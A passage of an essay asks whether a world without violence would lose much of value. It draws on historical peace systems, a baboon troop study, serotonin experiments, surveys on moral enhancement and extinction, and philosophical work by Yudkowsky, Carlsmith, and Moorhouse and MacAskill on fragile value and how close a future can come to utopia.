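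Quakers dominated the government of Pennsylvania for about seventy years after William Penn founded the colony in 1681. In Thing of Things' *Quaker Peace Testimony*, a Quaker essayist points out that the colony fought no wars in that time but could rely on the British army. Its pacifism also had limits. The essayist says that Quakers accept police officers and proportionate force against someone about to kill. Colonial Pennsylvania hanged murderers, and some Quakers owned slaves. In 1745, when New England asked for help to buy gunpowder, the assembly voted money for bread, flour, wheat and "other grain". According to Benjamin Franklin, the governor took this to mean grains of gunpowder.

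Penn had made peace with the Lenape, who already lived there, but in 1737 his sons cheated them out of a large area of land. Lenape warriors began raiding frontier settlements in 1755. The governor declared war the next year, and several Quakers gave up their seats in the assembly. The essayist concludes that Quaker pacifism "has never been tested against reality". This seems too harsh, because the colonists lived for decades beside people who could have attacked them, and fraud did at least as much to end the peace as the lack of an army. But nobody knows how Pennsylvania would have fared against France or Spain without British help.

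Peace did not make the colonists less ambitious. Philadelphia became one of the largest towns in British America, with rich merchants and bitter elections. The Quakers disapproved of theatre and music because they thought them worldly rather than violent, so pacifism did not cause Philadelphia's shortage of plays.

### Neighbours who stopped fighting each other

Some groups of societies have kept the peace among themselves without giving up their weapons. The anthropologist Douglas Fry calls them peace systems, which Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021) define in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* as "clusters of neighbouring societies that do not make war with each other". According to the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Do Peaceful Social Systems Exist?*, the researchers identified 16 peace systems in anthropological and historical writings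 and analysed them using correlations and machine learning.

Fry and colleagues found that members of peace systems had a stronger common identity, depended on each other more, and had more leaders who worked for peace than societies in a comparison group. They also had more norms, values, rituals and myths that discouraged war. In the machine-learning analysis, these norms, rituals and values were the most important for distinguishing peace systems from other societies.

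The direction of causation is less clear. Long periods of peace may lead people to value peace, rather than the other way round. Norms against attacking one's neighbours are also so close to the definition of a peace system that we would expect peace systems to have more of them. Sixteen cases is also a small number for machine learning.

The members of a peace system can still fight outsiders. UNCG's *A Path Away From War*, a page from Fry's university, cites the five Nordic nations and the five tribes of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, as examples of peace systems. The Haudenosaunee replaced chronic warfare among themselves with unity and law, but in the 1640s they destroyed the neighbouring Huron confederacy. The Nordic countries have not fought each other since 1814, but all five belong to NATO and rely partly on American nuclear weapons. In the Independent Media Institute's *How humanity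 can realistically prevent war from ever happening again* (2021), Fry also counts the European Union as a peace system, and most of its members belong to NATO.

Rivalry survives in these peace systems. The Haudenosaunee played lacrosse, the Nordic countries play ice hockey, and villages in the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, another of Fry's examples, wrestle each other at festivals. The Nordic countries have clearly not given up art or ambition either. This is good evidence that neighbours can stop fighting wars with each other without becoming dull. It is weaker evidence about a pacifist world, because the members of a peace system still have murderers, violent husbands and armies.

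### A gentler troop of baboons

None of these societies had its most violent people suddenly removed, but an accident removed the more aggressive males from a troop of wild baboons in Kenya. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes the group, called Forest Troop, which slept near a tourist lodge. In the early 1980s the lodge enlarged its rubbish pit, and some of the troop's males began going there at dawn to eat. They had to compete with another troop for the food, and they were more aggressive than the males who stayed away, though no older and no higher in rank on average. In 1983 infected meat in the pit started an outbreak of tuberculosis. Within three years it had killed all the males who ate there, who made up 46 per cent of the troop's adult males, but no other member of Forest Troop.

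The surviving males were less aggressive. Male baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence, and by 1993 every adult male in Forest Troop had joined after the outbreak. Sapolsky and Share observed these newcomers until 1996 and compared them with the troop's males before the outbreak and with males in a troop about 50 kilometres away.

Forest Troop's males in the 1990s had about as many aggressive encounters as males in the comparison groups, but they attacked females less often, and high-ranking males harassed those far below them less. In the comparison groups, about 80 per cent of dominance contests were between males more than two ranks apart, when the outcome was hardly in doubt. The share in Forest Troop was significantly lower. Males of neighbouring rank still competed and changed places about as often as elsewhere, and the top male still kept his position for about a year.

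Life was easier for low-ranking males. Before the outbreak, they had raised levels of stress hormones, but in the 1990s they did not. Sapolsky and Share also darted males with a drug that causes anxiety. It made low-ranking males in the other troop scratch themselves and grind their teeth more, but it had no such effect on those in Forest Troop.

This troop was hardly peaceful, let alone pacifist, but it had less bullying and just as much competition for rank, the kind of combination that defenders of a pacifist world hope for. The evidence comes from one troop with only ten adult males in the later period, and Sapolsky and Share did not measure curiosity or daring. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, a commentary on their work, points out that even in human cultures, warmth or distance is hard to capture with behavioural measures.

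The change persisted after new males joined the troop. Five young males joined Forest Troop while Sapolsky and Share were watching, and 12 joined the comparison groups. The five drove females away from food as often as newcomers elsewhere did, so the troop had not simply attracted gentle males. But Forest Troop's females groomed newcomers much sooner, and sat near them more often, than females in the comparison groups did. Sapolsky and Share suggest that the young males became less aggressive because the females were friendly to them, or because they copied the older males. The troop had about two females for every male, which might have left the males with less to fight over. However, five other troops with at least as many females per male behaved more like the comparison groups.

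If people are like the baboons Sapolsky and Share studied, a peaceful culture might pass from one generation to the next without a treatment like betrization for every child. But they suggest, as does the hawk–dove model, that a newcomer who exploited the others' tolerance could destroy that culture.

### Serotonin and electric shocks

Tuberculosis removed animals along with all their traits, but a drug might change one trait and leave the others alone. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues have tested this possibility with citalopram, an antidepressant that blocks the reabsorption of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers.

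In their first experiment, healthy volunteers took citalopram, a different drug or a placebo, and then judged moral dilemmas. According to the abstract, quoted in Bownds (2010), citalopram made people more likely to call a harmful act forbidden, but only if the harm was emotionally striking. One dilemma was whether to push a very large man off a bridge, into the path of a trolley, to save five workers. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What moral virtues should we enhance* (2011) observes that whether the drug improved people's judgement depends on one's moral theory. Someone who thinks it is wrong to push the man will welcome the change, but someone who judges acts by their consequences may call it an impairment.

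The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. People on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers. This fits a greater reluctance to harm others, since a rejection costs the proposer money. But rejection is also the only way to punish a greedy proposer, and a pacifist could accept it because it injures nobody. Harris feared that a treatment for aggression would also weaken valuable reactions, and this result gives him some support.

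Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, then used real pain. They gave 89 volunteers either citalopram or a placebo, and adjusted an electric shock until each person found it mildly painful. The volunteers made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, but the shocks were sometimes for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices and carried it out.

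Crockett and colleagues described each person's choices using a number called κ (kappa), which measures aversion to harm. If we leave out an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the value of an option is

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for more money. At 0.5, one shock cancels out one unit of money, and at 0.8 it cancels out four. Each volunteer had one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger.

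| | Cost placed on a shock to oneself | Cost placed on a shock to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |

Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose an average of 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. The drug did not change how much pain they could stand or how much they disliked losses, and neither mood nor impulsiveness could explain the effect.

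Crockett and colleagues separated aversion to harm from several other traits, but citalopram increased people's reluctance to hurt others and their reluctance to get hurt by about the same amount. Lem's betrization had a similar side effect, since it made people less willing to risk their own lives. If a whole town took citalopram, fewer people might volunteer for dangerous rescue work, such as crewing lifeboats. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* links serotonin more generally to holding back whenever something unpleasant is likely to happen, whether or not anyone else would suffer.

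The researchers gave another 86 volunteers either a placebo or levodopa, which raises levels of dopamine, another chemical messenger. People on the placebo were more reluctant to shock the stranger than themselves. People on levodopa showed no significant difference, and chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than the placebo group did. Unlike citalopram, which changed people's reluctance to shock themselves and others together, levodopa changed the balance between the two. So it may be possible to alter concern for others separately from concern for oneself, although levodopa altered it in the wrong direction.

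These experiments are far from providing a cure for violence. The volunteers were healthy, the shocks were mild, and the effects of one dose may differ from those of long treatment. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* reports that a single dose of such a drug can lower serotonin in some parts of the brain. Like the robber, the volunteers were motivated by money. The torturer in the flat hurts his captive for nothing, and these results don't show whether citalopram would make him stop.

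### Who would take the pill?

Even a drug that removed only aggression would do little good if nobody wanted it. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked healthy young people which of their own traits they would use a drug to improve. People were much more reluctant to improve traits they thought were fundamental to who they were. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits by how fundamental people considered them, with reflexes and rote memory at the less fundamental end and empathy and kindness at the other. People most often explained their reluctance by saying they wanted to remain authentic.

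Moral views had surprisingly little to do with whether people would take a drug to improve themselves. Those who considered an improvement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legalised, but not more likely to take it. The reluctance to change fundamental traits probably wasn't deep, since it vanished when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling people to be themselves rather than enhancing them.

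Readers of the blog Overcoming Bias suggested other reasons why few people want to be kinder. Many may think they are kind enough already, or may not like to admit that they aren't. One reader worried that a pill would make him kinder in every encounter, including those in which he was already as kind as he should be. This worry is sensible if one person takes the pill alone, but much less so if everybody takes it.

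Later research fits the general pattern. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds 2020) reports a study in which people preferred to improve traits that had little to do with morality. But *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (Kara-Yakoubian 2023) notes that such results may come from restrictive methods, and describes two large studies in which Jessie Sun and colleagues asked people how they imagined becoming more moral and why they might want to. The main reason people gave was that it would be good for them.

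In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) asked 293 Americans to imagine a 13-year-old bully and a four-week programme to increase the child's empathy. Some read about a daily pill and others about a daily video game, both equally safe and effective. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the bully taking part was 42 points lower for the pill than for the video game. The gap was 43 points when the question was about making all children take part. People were also about 13 points more willing to require the pill for someone else's child than for their own.

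Most of these people seem to have objected to the pill rather than the empathy. Someone who dislikes the idea of drugging children may still be happy for them to grow up without wanting to hurt anyone.

Budić, Galjak and Rakić (2021), in *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, set out to repeat the American survey with 337 volunteers in Serbia, most of them urban and well educated. The most important pattern they found in the answers about biomedical treatments was how personal a case was, for example whether it involved the respondent's own child. The second was what they called fear of change, which included worries about identity, free will and tradition. This sounds like status quo bias, though a person can have good reasons to fear a particular change.

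Larger surveys find that people are fairly open to enhancement in general. Immordino, Macis and colleagues, in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, asked 5,556 Americans about imaginary technologies, and about 53 per cent said they would adopt the one described to them. Describing the technology as enhancing rather than restorative lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as mentioning severe side effects did.

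Riis, Specker and their colleagues asked about adding kindness or empathy, which is different from removing aggression. A man might not want more empathy but be glad to stop losing his temper, and a very kind woman might still want to be able to hit a burglar. To find out what people think of a pacifist world, researchers would have to ask separately about giving up violence and giving up pleasure in cruelty. They would also have to tell respondents whether everyone else would change at the same time.

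### How much of a good thing?

People might reject a pacifist world simply because they do not want life to be perfect. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people how much health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem they would choose if they could have any amount. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine places, and then 5,650 in 27 countries.

Most people chose less than the maximum. The average ideal was usually between 70 and 80 out of 100, where 100 meant, for example, only happiness and no sadness ever. In the first survey, more than a third of people wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted perfect happiness. When Hornsey and colleagues offered people an imaginary pill for eternal youth, the median answer was to live to 120.

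Ideals were a little lower in places that Hornsey and colleagues called holistic, where traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism treat good and bad as parts of one whole. In the second survey, people's ideals for their own lives averaged about 72 in these places, compared with 78 elsewhere. Some people in cultures like these may avoid the ends of a scale, but Hornsey and colleagues point out that people there also chose shorter lives when they could write down any number.

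So Yudkowsky is not unusual in preferring a life with some pain. But a pacifist world would still contain grief and heartbreak, so these answers do not count against it.

Hornsey and colleagues also asked about the ideal society, with nine questions on matters such as morality, ambition, creativity and crime. In the second survey, country averages ranged from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines. These averages combine all nine answers, so they don't show whether people want some crime. If everyone in a country chose 100 on the crime question, meaning no crime at all, and averaged 66 on the other eight, the country's average would be only about 70. The separate answers would be more useful, especially if they showed whether people who wanted no crime also wanted plenty of ambition.

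### Extinction and a promised utopia

A world with no people in it would also have no violence. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment of Parfit's to study how bad people think human extinction would be. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people agree that the first is best and the last is worst. The researchers wanted to know whether people see a greater difference in badness between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

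Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will think the first step is worse, since it kills four times as many people as the second. Someone who thinks about all the generations that would never live will think the second is worse, because humanity can recover from losing 80 per cent of its people but not from losing everyone. Parfit held the second view. Schubert and colleagues describe people who agree with him as finding extinction uniquely bad.

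They gave different people different versions of the story. One was about zebras instead of humans, and in another the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, humanity would eventually have a very long future, better than today in every way, unless it died out. The table shows how many people found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

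| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Promise of utopia | 77% | 67% |

The promise had a similar effect on Oxford students, raising the figure from 37 to 77 per cent. Another group consisted of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who read the original version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86 per cent already found extinction uniquely bad.

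Many people apparently gave little thought to the long-term future until someone mentioned it. Once reminded, they also cared how good it would be, since the promise of utopia had a larger effect than the reminder alone. In another survey, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse.

The utopia resembled a pacifist world in having no wars or crimes, but it also had no depression or sadness. We therefore can't tell from the results how much people cared about the peace and how much about the happiness. Schubert and colleagues could find out by asking one group about a future just like the present but without violence, and another group about one without depression instead. Parfit had called his first outcome "peace", but Schubert and colleagues called it "no catastrophe" because the pleasant associations of "peace" might have influenced the answers.

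*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 66 and 70 per cent of people in its American and Chinese surveys said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, while between 21 and 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad. Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight problems for society to work on, just below improving law and order. They ranked health care first.

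Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority. The median answer fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent when they first asked about a threat to a city of a million people, but people did not give extinction more priority over other problems. Teaching them to calculate expected value did not change their priorities either. People's rankings evidently depend on something other than probability multiplied by value.

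### What people want and what is good

None of the peaceful groups was a whole world, and this distorts the evidence in both directions. The Moriori suffered because of invaders who would not have attacked if they too had been pacifists, so the fate of the Moriori makes universal pacifism look worse than it would be. Pennsylvania and the Nordic countries had powerful friends who were willing to fight for them, so their success may make it look better than it would be. They could also use inventions that other people had developed for war. A pacifist world would have no military research to draw on, but it could use the money and engineers that other worlds devote to weapons.

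The surveys raise an older problem. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore replied that something is visible if people can see it, but desirable only if it is good to desire it. People can desire bad things, as the torturer in the flat does when he wants very much to go on.

People's wishes can still be useful evidence, especially if they know what they are choosing between. Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. War refugees who have settled in a safe country have experienced both violence and peace, and few of them want the violence back. But most of them were its victims, so a fair survey would also have to include the people who enjoyed it.

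## How much a future loses when one thing is missing

Few people would want to bring violence back, but a pacifist world could still fall well short of the best one. The earlier table of invented values rated it 80 out of 100, on the assumption that a world missing one thing keeps most of its value. Some writers on the long-run future doubt this. They think a future could have nearly everything people care about and still be worth almost nothing because one thing is missing.

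### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. He was thinking of a future controlled by a very powerful mind, such as a machine, that might share nearly all human values but not all.

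Suppose such a mind lacks only boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing over and over. It works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Every moment might be delightful, but Yudkowsky thought such a future would be pointless.

Another mind might value the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether anybody really had. A third might care about real discoveries but not about consciousness, and fill the universe with machines that make discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky was not sure that this future was possible.

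Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind without the human wish for endless novelty would not be making a mistake by its own standards, so it would have no mistake to notice. Any mind has reason to explore its options for a while, but most would then keep using the best one they had found. Humans want endless novelty because of the peculiar way they evolved. If a value like this disappeared, nobody would remain who wanted to restore it.

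Yudkowsky wrote that more than one "single blow" could destroy all value, but that some would not. His argument therefore leaves open whether a good future needs violence. Losing boredom would be disastrous because boredom affects how people pursue everything else they enjoy. Cruelty does not seem to have a similar role, since people who had lost their taste for it would still be conscious, tire of repetition, and want their discoveries to be real.

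He also accepted that people can improve their morals, as long as they judge the change by standards they already have. Most people's standards condemn cruelty, so giving it up after reflection would be an improvement of this kind. It would be more worrying if somebody removed violence without understanding what else would be lost with it.

### Slightly wrong values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). He thinks readers easily draw a broader lesson from Yudkowsky, that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to produce worthless or horrible futures. The closest he has seen to a formal argument for this is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree about all the options people normally consider. But a powerful optimiser searches far more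 options, and the one that scores highest on the wrong values may be no better than a random arrangement of matter when judged by the right values.

The number of assaults is a reasonable guide to how good a society is until somebody does everything possible to reduce it. A government with ordinary powers that wanted as few assaults as possible might improve street lighting and treat alcoholics, and most people would approve. With unlimited powers, it might keep each person locked in a separate room, or make sure there were no people at all.

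Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two sets of values diverge. He also mentions Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of small difference. Removing boredom is a much bigger change than making people a little more patient.

Carlsmith's main observation is that the argument could apply to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or pleasant illusions, futures that Yudkowsky considered worthless. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out that moral systems agree in everyday cases, such as giving to charity, but diverge wildly at the extremes. Taken far enough, religious morality might have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible,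 would fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians, who share much with them but care only about reducing suffering, would prefer an empty universe.

People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that still needs defending. Many people want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and reflection may not change that.

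Taken to its extreme, the argument would lead each person to distrust everyone else with the future, and even themselves after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith does not accept this. He thinks many people would create something far better than a universe full of paperclips, the standard example of what a machine with worthless goals might make. He also suggests that if small differences between people turn out not to matter much, this may be a clue about how much such differences matter in machines.

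Pacifists' values would differ slightly from ours too. If the argument applied to every difference in values, however small, it would imply that a future run by pacifists would be worthless, but few of us think that about a future run by our gentlest friends. The argument is also weaker when no single mind can impose its values on everyone. Pacifists could still dominate each other through wealth, fraud or majority votes, but none of them could seize power by force.

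### Adding and multiplying

Whether one omission ruins a future depends on how the ingredients of a good world combine. Suppose the best world has ten equally important ingredients, and any other world gets a score for each, from 0 if it is absent to 1 if it is as good as in the best world. A world's value, as a share of the best world's, is the average of its ten scores if the ingredients add, and the product of those scores if they multiply.

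| Scores | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| One ingredient absent, nine complete | 90% | 0% |
| One at half strength, nine complete | 95% | 50% |
| Two at half strength, eight complete | 90% | 25% |
| All ten at nine tenths of full strength | 90% | 35% |

Adding suits things that people can enjoy separately. Someone who never hears music can still enjoy the sea, and more time at sea may make up for some of the missing music. Multiplying suits conditions that other good things depend on. If nobody is conscious, nobody can enjoy music or the sea, and more of either would not help.

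A realistic formula probably combines the two, for example

consciousness × variety × (music + friendship + knowledge + …).

On this formula, a world without music loses only part of its value, but a world without consciousness loses all of it. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that only some single losses would destroy all value.

Other ingredients affect everything without being essential. Chronic pain spoils work, friendship and holidays, but a life with it can still be worth living. We could represent this with a factor that never falls below, say, 0.7, so that even the worst case removes only 30 per cent of the value. Some ingredients can also replace each other. If a good life needs danger, and people can find it either in war or at sea, then a world without war loses no value as long as the sea provides enough danger.

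Multiplication does not work for evils. If cruelty and terror each scored −1, their product would be +1, so together they would make the world better. We therefore have to subtract suffering separately, which counts against the violent world before we consider its ingredients.

Violence also damages other ingredients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it reduces safety, trust and freedom to 0.9 each, while a pacifist world has all three in full but only 0.8 of the excitement. The other ingredients are complete in both worlds. Adding gives the violent world 97 per cent of the best possible value and the pacifist world 98 per cent. Multiplying gives them 73 and 80 per cent. Multiplying therefore lowers the pacifist world's score a lot, but it can lower the violent world's score even more.

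### A pleasant future that misses most of what was possible

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future if humanity survives. They call a future a eutopia if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50 per cent.

They define these percentages using gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if having it for certain is as good as a 50 per cent chance of the best one and a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Giving the pacifist world 80 per cent therefore means that it is as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best world and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks that gamble is worse than the pacifist world would give the pacifist world a higher number.

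Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case, which they call common-sense utopia, is close to a pacifist world. A hundred billion people live there at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war. In a summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), they say their intuitions strongly favour this future over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, but they conclude these intuitions are mistaken.

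They argue that a single flaw could cost such a future most of its potential value without anyone there noticing. It might have far too few people, since a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system. People might treat conscious machines as property. They might spend their lives on achievement and friendship when only bliss matters, or settle for bliss when achievement and friendship matter more. They might even ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural. Often no choice is safe, because plausible moral theories recommend opposite things.

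Moorhouse and MacAskill do not include a shortage of violence in their list of flaws, and they name conflict as one reason the present world falls so far short. However, they note in *Better Futures*, the MacAskill series that includes the essay, that many past societies would have been appalled by the modern loss of honour and warrior virtues.

To explain how one flaw could remove so much value, they suggest treating value as a product of factors. In their example, six factors average 0.78, but one is only 0.03, so the product is about 0.02. In a more general model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but the expected value of their product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand scores above roughly 0.48.

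The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If a society that gets one thing right tends to get the others right too, good futures are much more likely. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same value, the expected product is one sixth, or about 0.17, although each factor still averages 0.5. Pacifists might benefit from such a correlation if people who cannot win by force listen to each other more carefully. But a society that disliked quarrels might also avoid discussing its mistakes.

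### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and easygoing if a wide range does. They argue that most plausible views are fussy.

On some views, value has no upper limit, and twice as many equally happy people are always twice as good. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A pacifist world confined to Earth would achieve far less still, but nearly all of the shortfall would come from its size rather than its pacifism.

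Other views have an upper limit, so that beyond some point more happy people add very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that whether such a view is easy to satisfy depends on how it treats bad things. Suppose that the value of good things approaches an upper limit of 1, and the value of bad things separately approaches a lower limit of −1. One solar system of happy people gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and one solar system of misery gets just as far towards the lower one. If a civilisation spans all 10²² stars within reach, with misery around only one of them, its good things are worth almost 1 but its bad things subtract more than 0.5, so it does not count as mostly great.

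On this view, a tiny amount of cruelty can spoil an enormous and otherwise wonderful future. Someone who accepts this view has a strong reason to want everyone to be pacifist, and would hardly mind if life became slightly less exciting as a result.

Alternatively, we could subtract the bad things from the good ones before applying the limit. Misery around a few stars would then make almost no difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is probably easygoing, but they object that it gives strange results when good and bad are almost in balance. A future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough happiness elsewhere to cancel it out, would be worth nothing, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great.

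OscarD, a reader of the summary, suggested avoiding this by multiplying people's average welfare by a function of population size that eventually levels off. In the example, average welfare would remain close to zero, so one more happy solar system would barely matter. MacAskill replied that Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, and agreed that it solved this problem. One of his objections was that it would make the value of what happens in one place depend on people elsewhere.

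Nobody knows which of these views is right. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on each of two views with an upper limit and 0.0001 on a view without one. If we consider the three equally likely, the average is about 0.53. But this average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view, which they call arbitrary. Other ways of comparing the views can change which option seems best. A value of 80 for the pacifist world is therefore reasonable on some moral views and far too high on others.

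Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary in August 2025, accepted that a future whose value is the product of many factors would leave a lot of room for improvement, but argued that improving it would achieve little. If ten factors each stand at one tenth, the future has a ten-billionth of its potential value. Perfecting one factor makes the future ten times better, but it still has only a billionth. Shulman thought that far more was at stake in futures where people tend to get things right unless a catastrophe such as a permanent dictatorship stops them. MacAskill replied that Shulman would be right if there were a hundred factors, but might not be if there were five, and that society might already have got all but one of the five right.

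Shulman's point also applies to violence. Even if a taste for fighting were one of many factors that multiply together, restoring it would add little value to a world that had most of the others wrong.

Percentages can also make a future sound worse than it is. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse pointed out that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Common-sense utopia might also achieve only a tiny fraction, yet it would be radically better than the present world, and its joy, freedom and discoveries could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. A low percentage wouldn't show that a pacifist world was bad either, even if life there were less wonderful than in common-sense utopia.

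Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to finding a small island. Another participant in the discussion questioned whether aiming at such a narrow target was useful in practice, and preferred to improve the ship, so that society reliably moved towards better waters even if it never reached the island. This seems sensible when nobody knows where the island is. Becoming pacifist could be one such improvement, as long as people could still notice and correct whatever else was wrong.

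A reader of the LessWrong copy of the summary doubted that the answers matter yet, because well-intentioned people who controlled advanced AI could work them out later. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if nobody makes an irreversible choice first. A treatment that everyone passed on to their children might be such a choice.

### From strong utopia downwards

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. He and Rob Bensinger have sorted possible futures into seven bands, and they define most of the boundaries with descriptions rather than percentages.

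| Band | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations, where people lead fuller lives and suffer far fewer pointless misfortunes |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a typical fairly happy person in 2022 |
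| Conscious meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, and with plenty of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | Similar in value, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

A pacifist world could belong to any of the first four bands. If pacifists spread across the reachable universe and lived as well as fairly happy people do today, their future would be pretty good. If they also had much richer lives and far fewer misfortunes, it would be a weak utopia. The higher bands require so many people that a pacifist world that never left Earth would probably be a conscious meh however happy its people were, though they would find that label very odd.

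A pacifist world could lose at most 5 per cent of the best world's value and still reach strong utopia. Suppose again that there are ten equal ingredients, and pacifism weakens only one. That ingredient must keep at least half its strength if the ingredients add, and at least 95 per cent if they multiply.

Soares thinks that the best futures would probably look unrecognisably alien, and that humans would achieve far less on their own than with the help of friendly superintelligent machines. If he is right, a world of ordinary humans would not be a strong utopia, whether or not they were pacifists.

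### What violence contributes

Contest, risk and drama plausibly help make a world good. Violence provides them, but so do elections, lifeboat rescues and unhappy love affairs. Even William James, who thought life needed struggle, looked for a substitute for war. If violence is only one source of these goods among many, the best world may well be pacifist.

Violence, as defined at the start, is force used against a person's will. Two boxers who agree to fight get contest, pain and danger without it, and a beating in the street adds only the victim's unwillingness. A critic who thinks violence is an ingredient in its own right would therefore have to name something valuable that depends on somebody being unwilling, and it is hard to think of a good example. The torturer's pleasure may depend on it, but hardly anyone considers that an essential part of the best world.

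It is even harder to believe that violence is one of the goods whose values multiply together to give the value of a world. If it were, a world without violence would be worth nothing, however much love, knowledge and adventure it contained. Many people have good lives without ever hitting anyone or watching a fight.

The more serious danger is that people would lose something else along with violence. In Stanisław Lem's *Return from the Stars*, the treatment that makes people peaceful also reduces their readiness to risk their lives by 87 per cent on average. If daring is one of ten equal ingredients of a good future, that loss leaves 91 per cent of the future's value when the ingredients are added together, but only 13 per cent when they are multiplied.

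| What disappears | Strength left in one ingredient | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only violence, because people find contest and danger elsewhere | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Violence and a little drama | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Violence and most daring, as in Lem's novel | 13% | 91% | 13% |
| Violence as an ingredient in itself | 0% | 90% | 0% |

If people find contest and danger without violence, a pacifist future loses nothing. If they lose a little drama, they should write better plays and climb more mountains, but that is hardly a reason to hurt anyone. If violence is one ingredient of a good future and the values of the ingredients add up, a pacifist world falls short of the best one by a tenth, but it is still better than a violent world that loses more than a tenth through fear and injury. Only someone who thinks that violence is an ingredient and that the values multiply has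 to conclude that the best world includes victims of violence.

The case from Lem's novel calls for a different response. If becoming peaceful took away most people's daring, and daring multiplied the value of everything else, the change could ruin the future even though violence itself was worth nothing. People should then look for another way to become peaceful. The citalopram experiments suggest that this danger could exist outside fiction, since volunteers became more reluctant to get hurt as well as to hurt others.

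## Cruel futures compared with empty ones

People who had lost most of their daring could still be glad to be alive, but a future full of deliberate suffering may be worse than one with nobody in it. On the invented values used earlier, becoming pacifist would improve the violent world by 20 points, from 60 to 80. If people were otherwise heading for the cruel world, at −50, the change would be an improvement of 130 points. The value of removing cruelty depends on how likely a cruel future is and whether it would be worse than an empty one.

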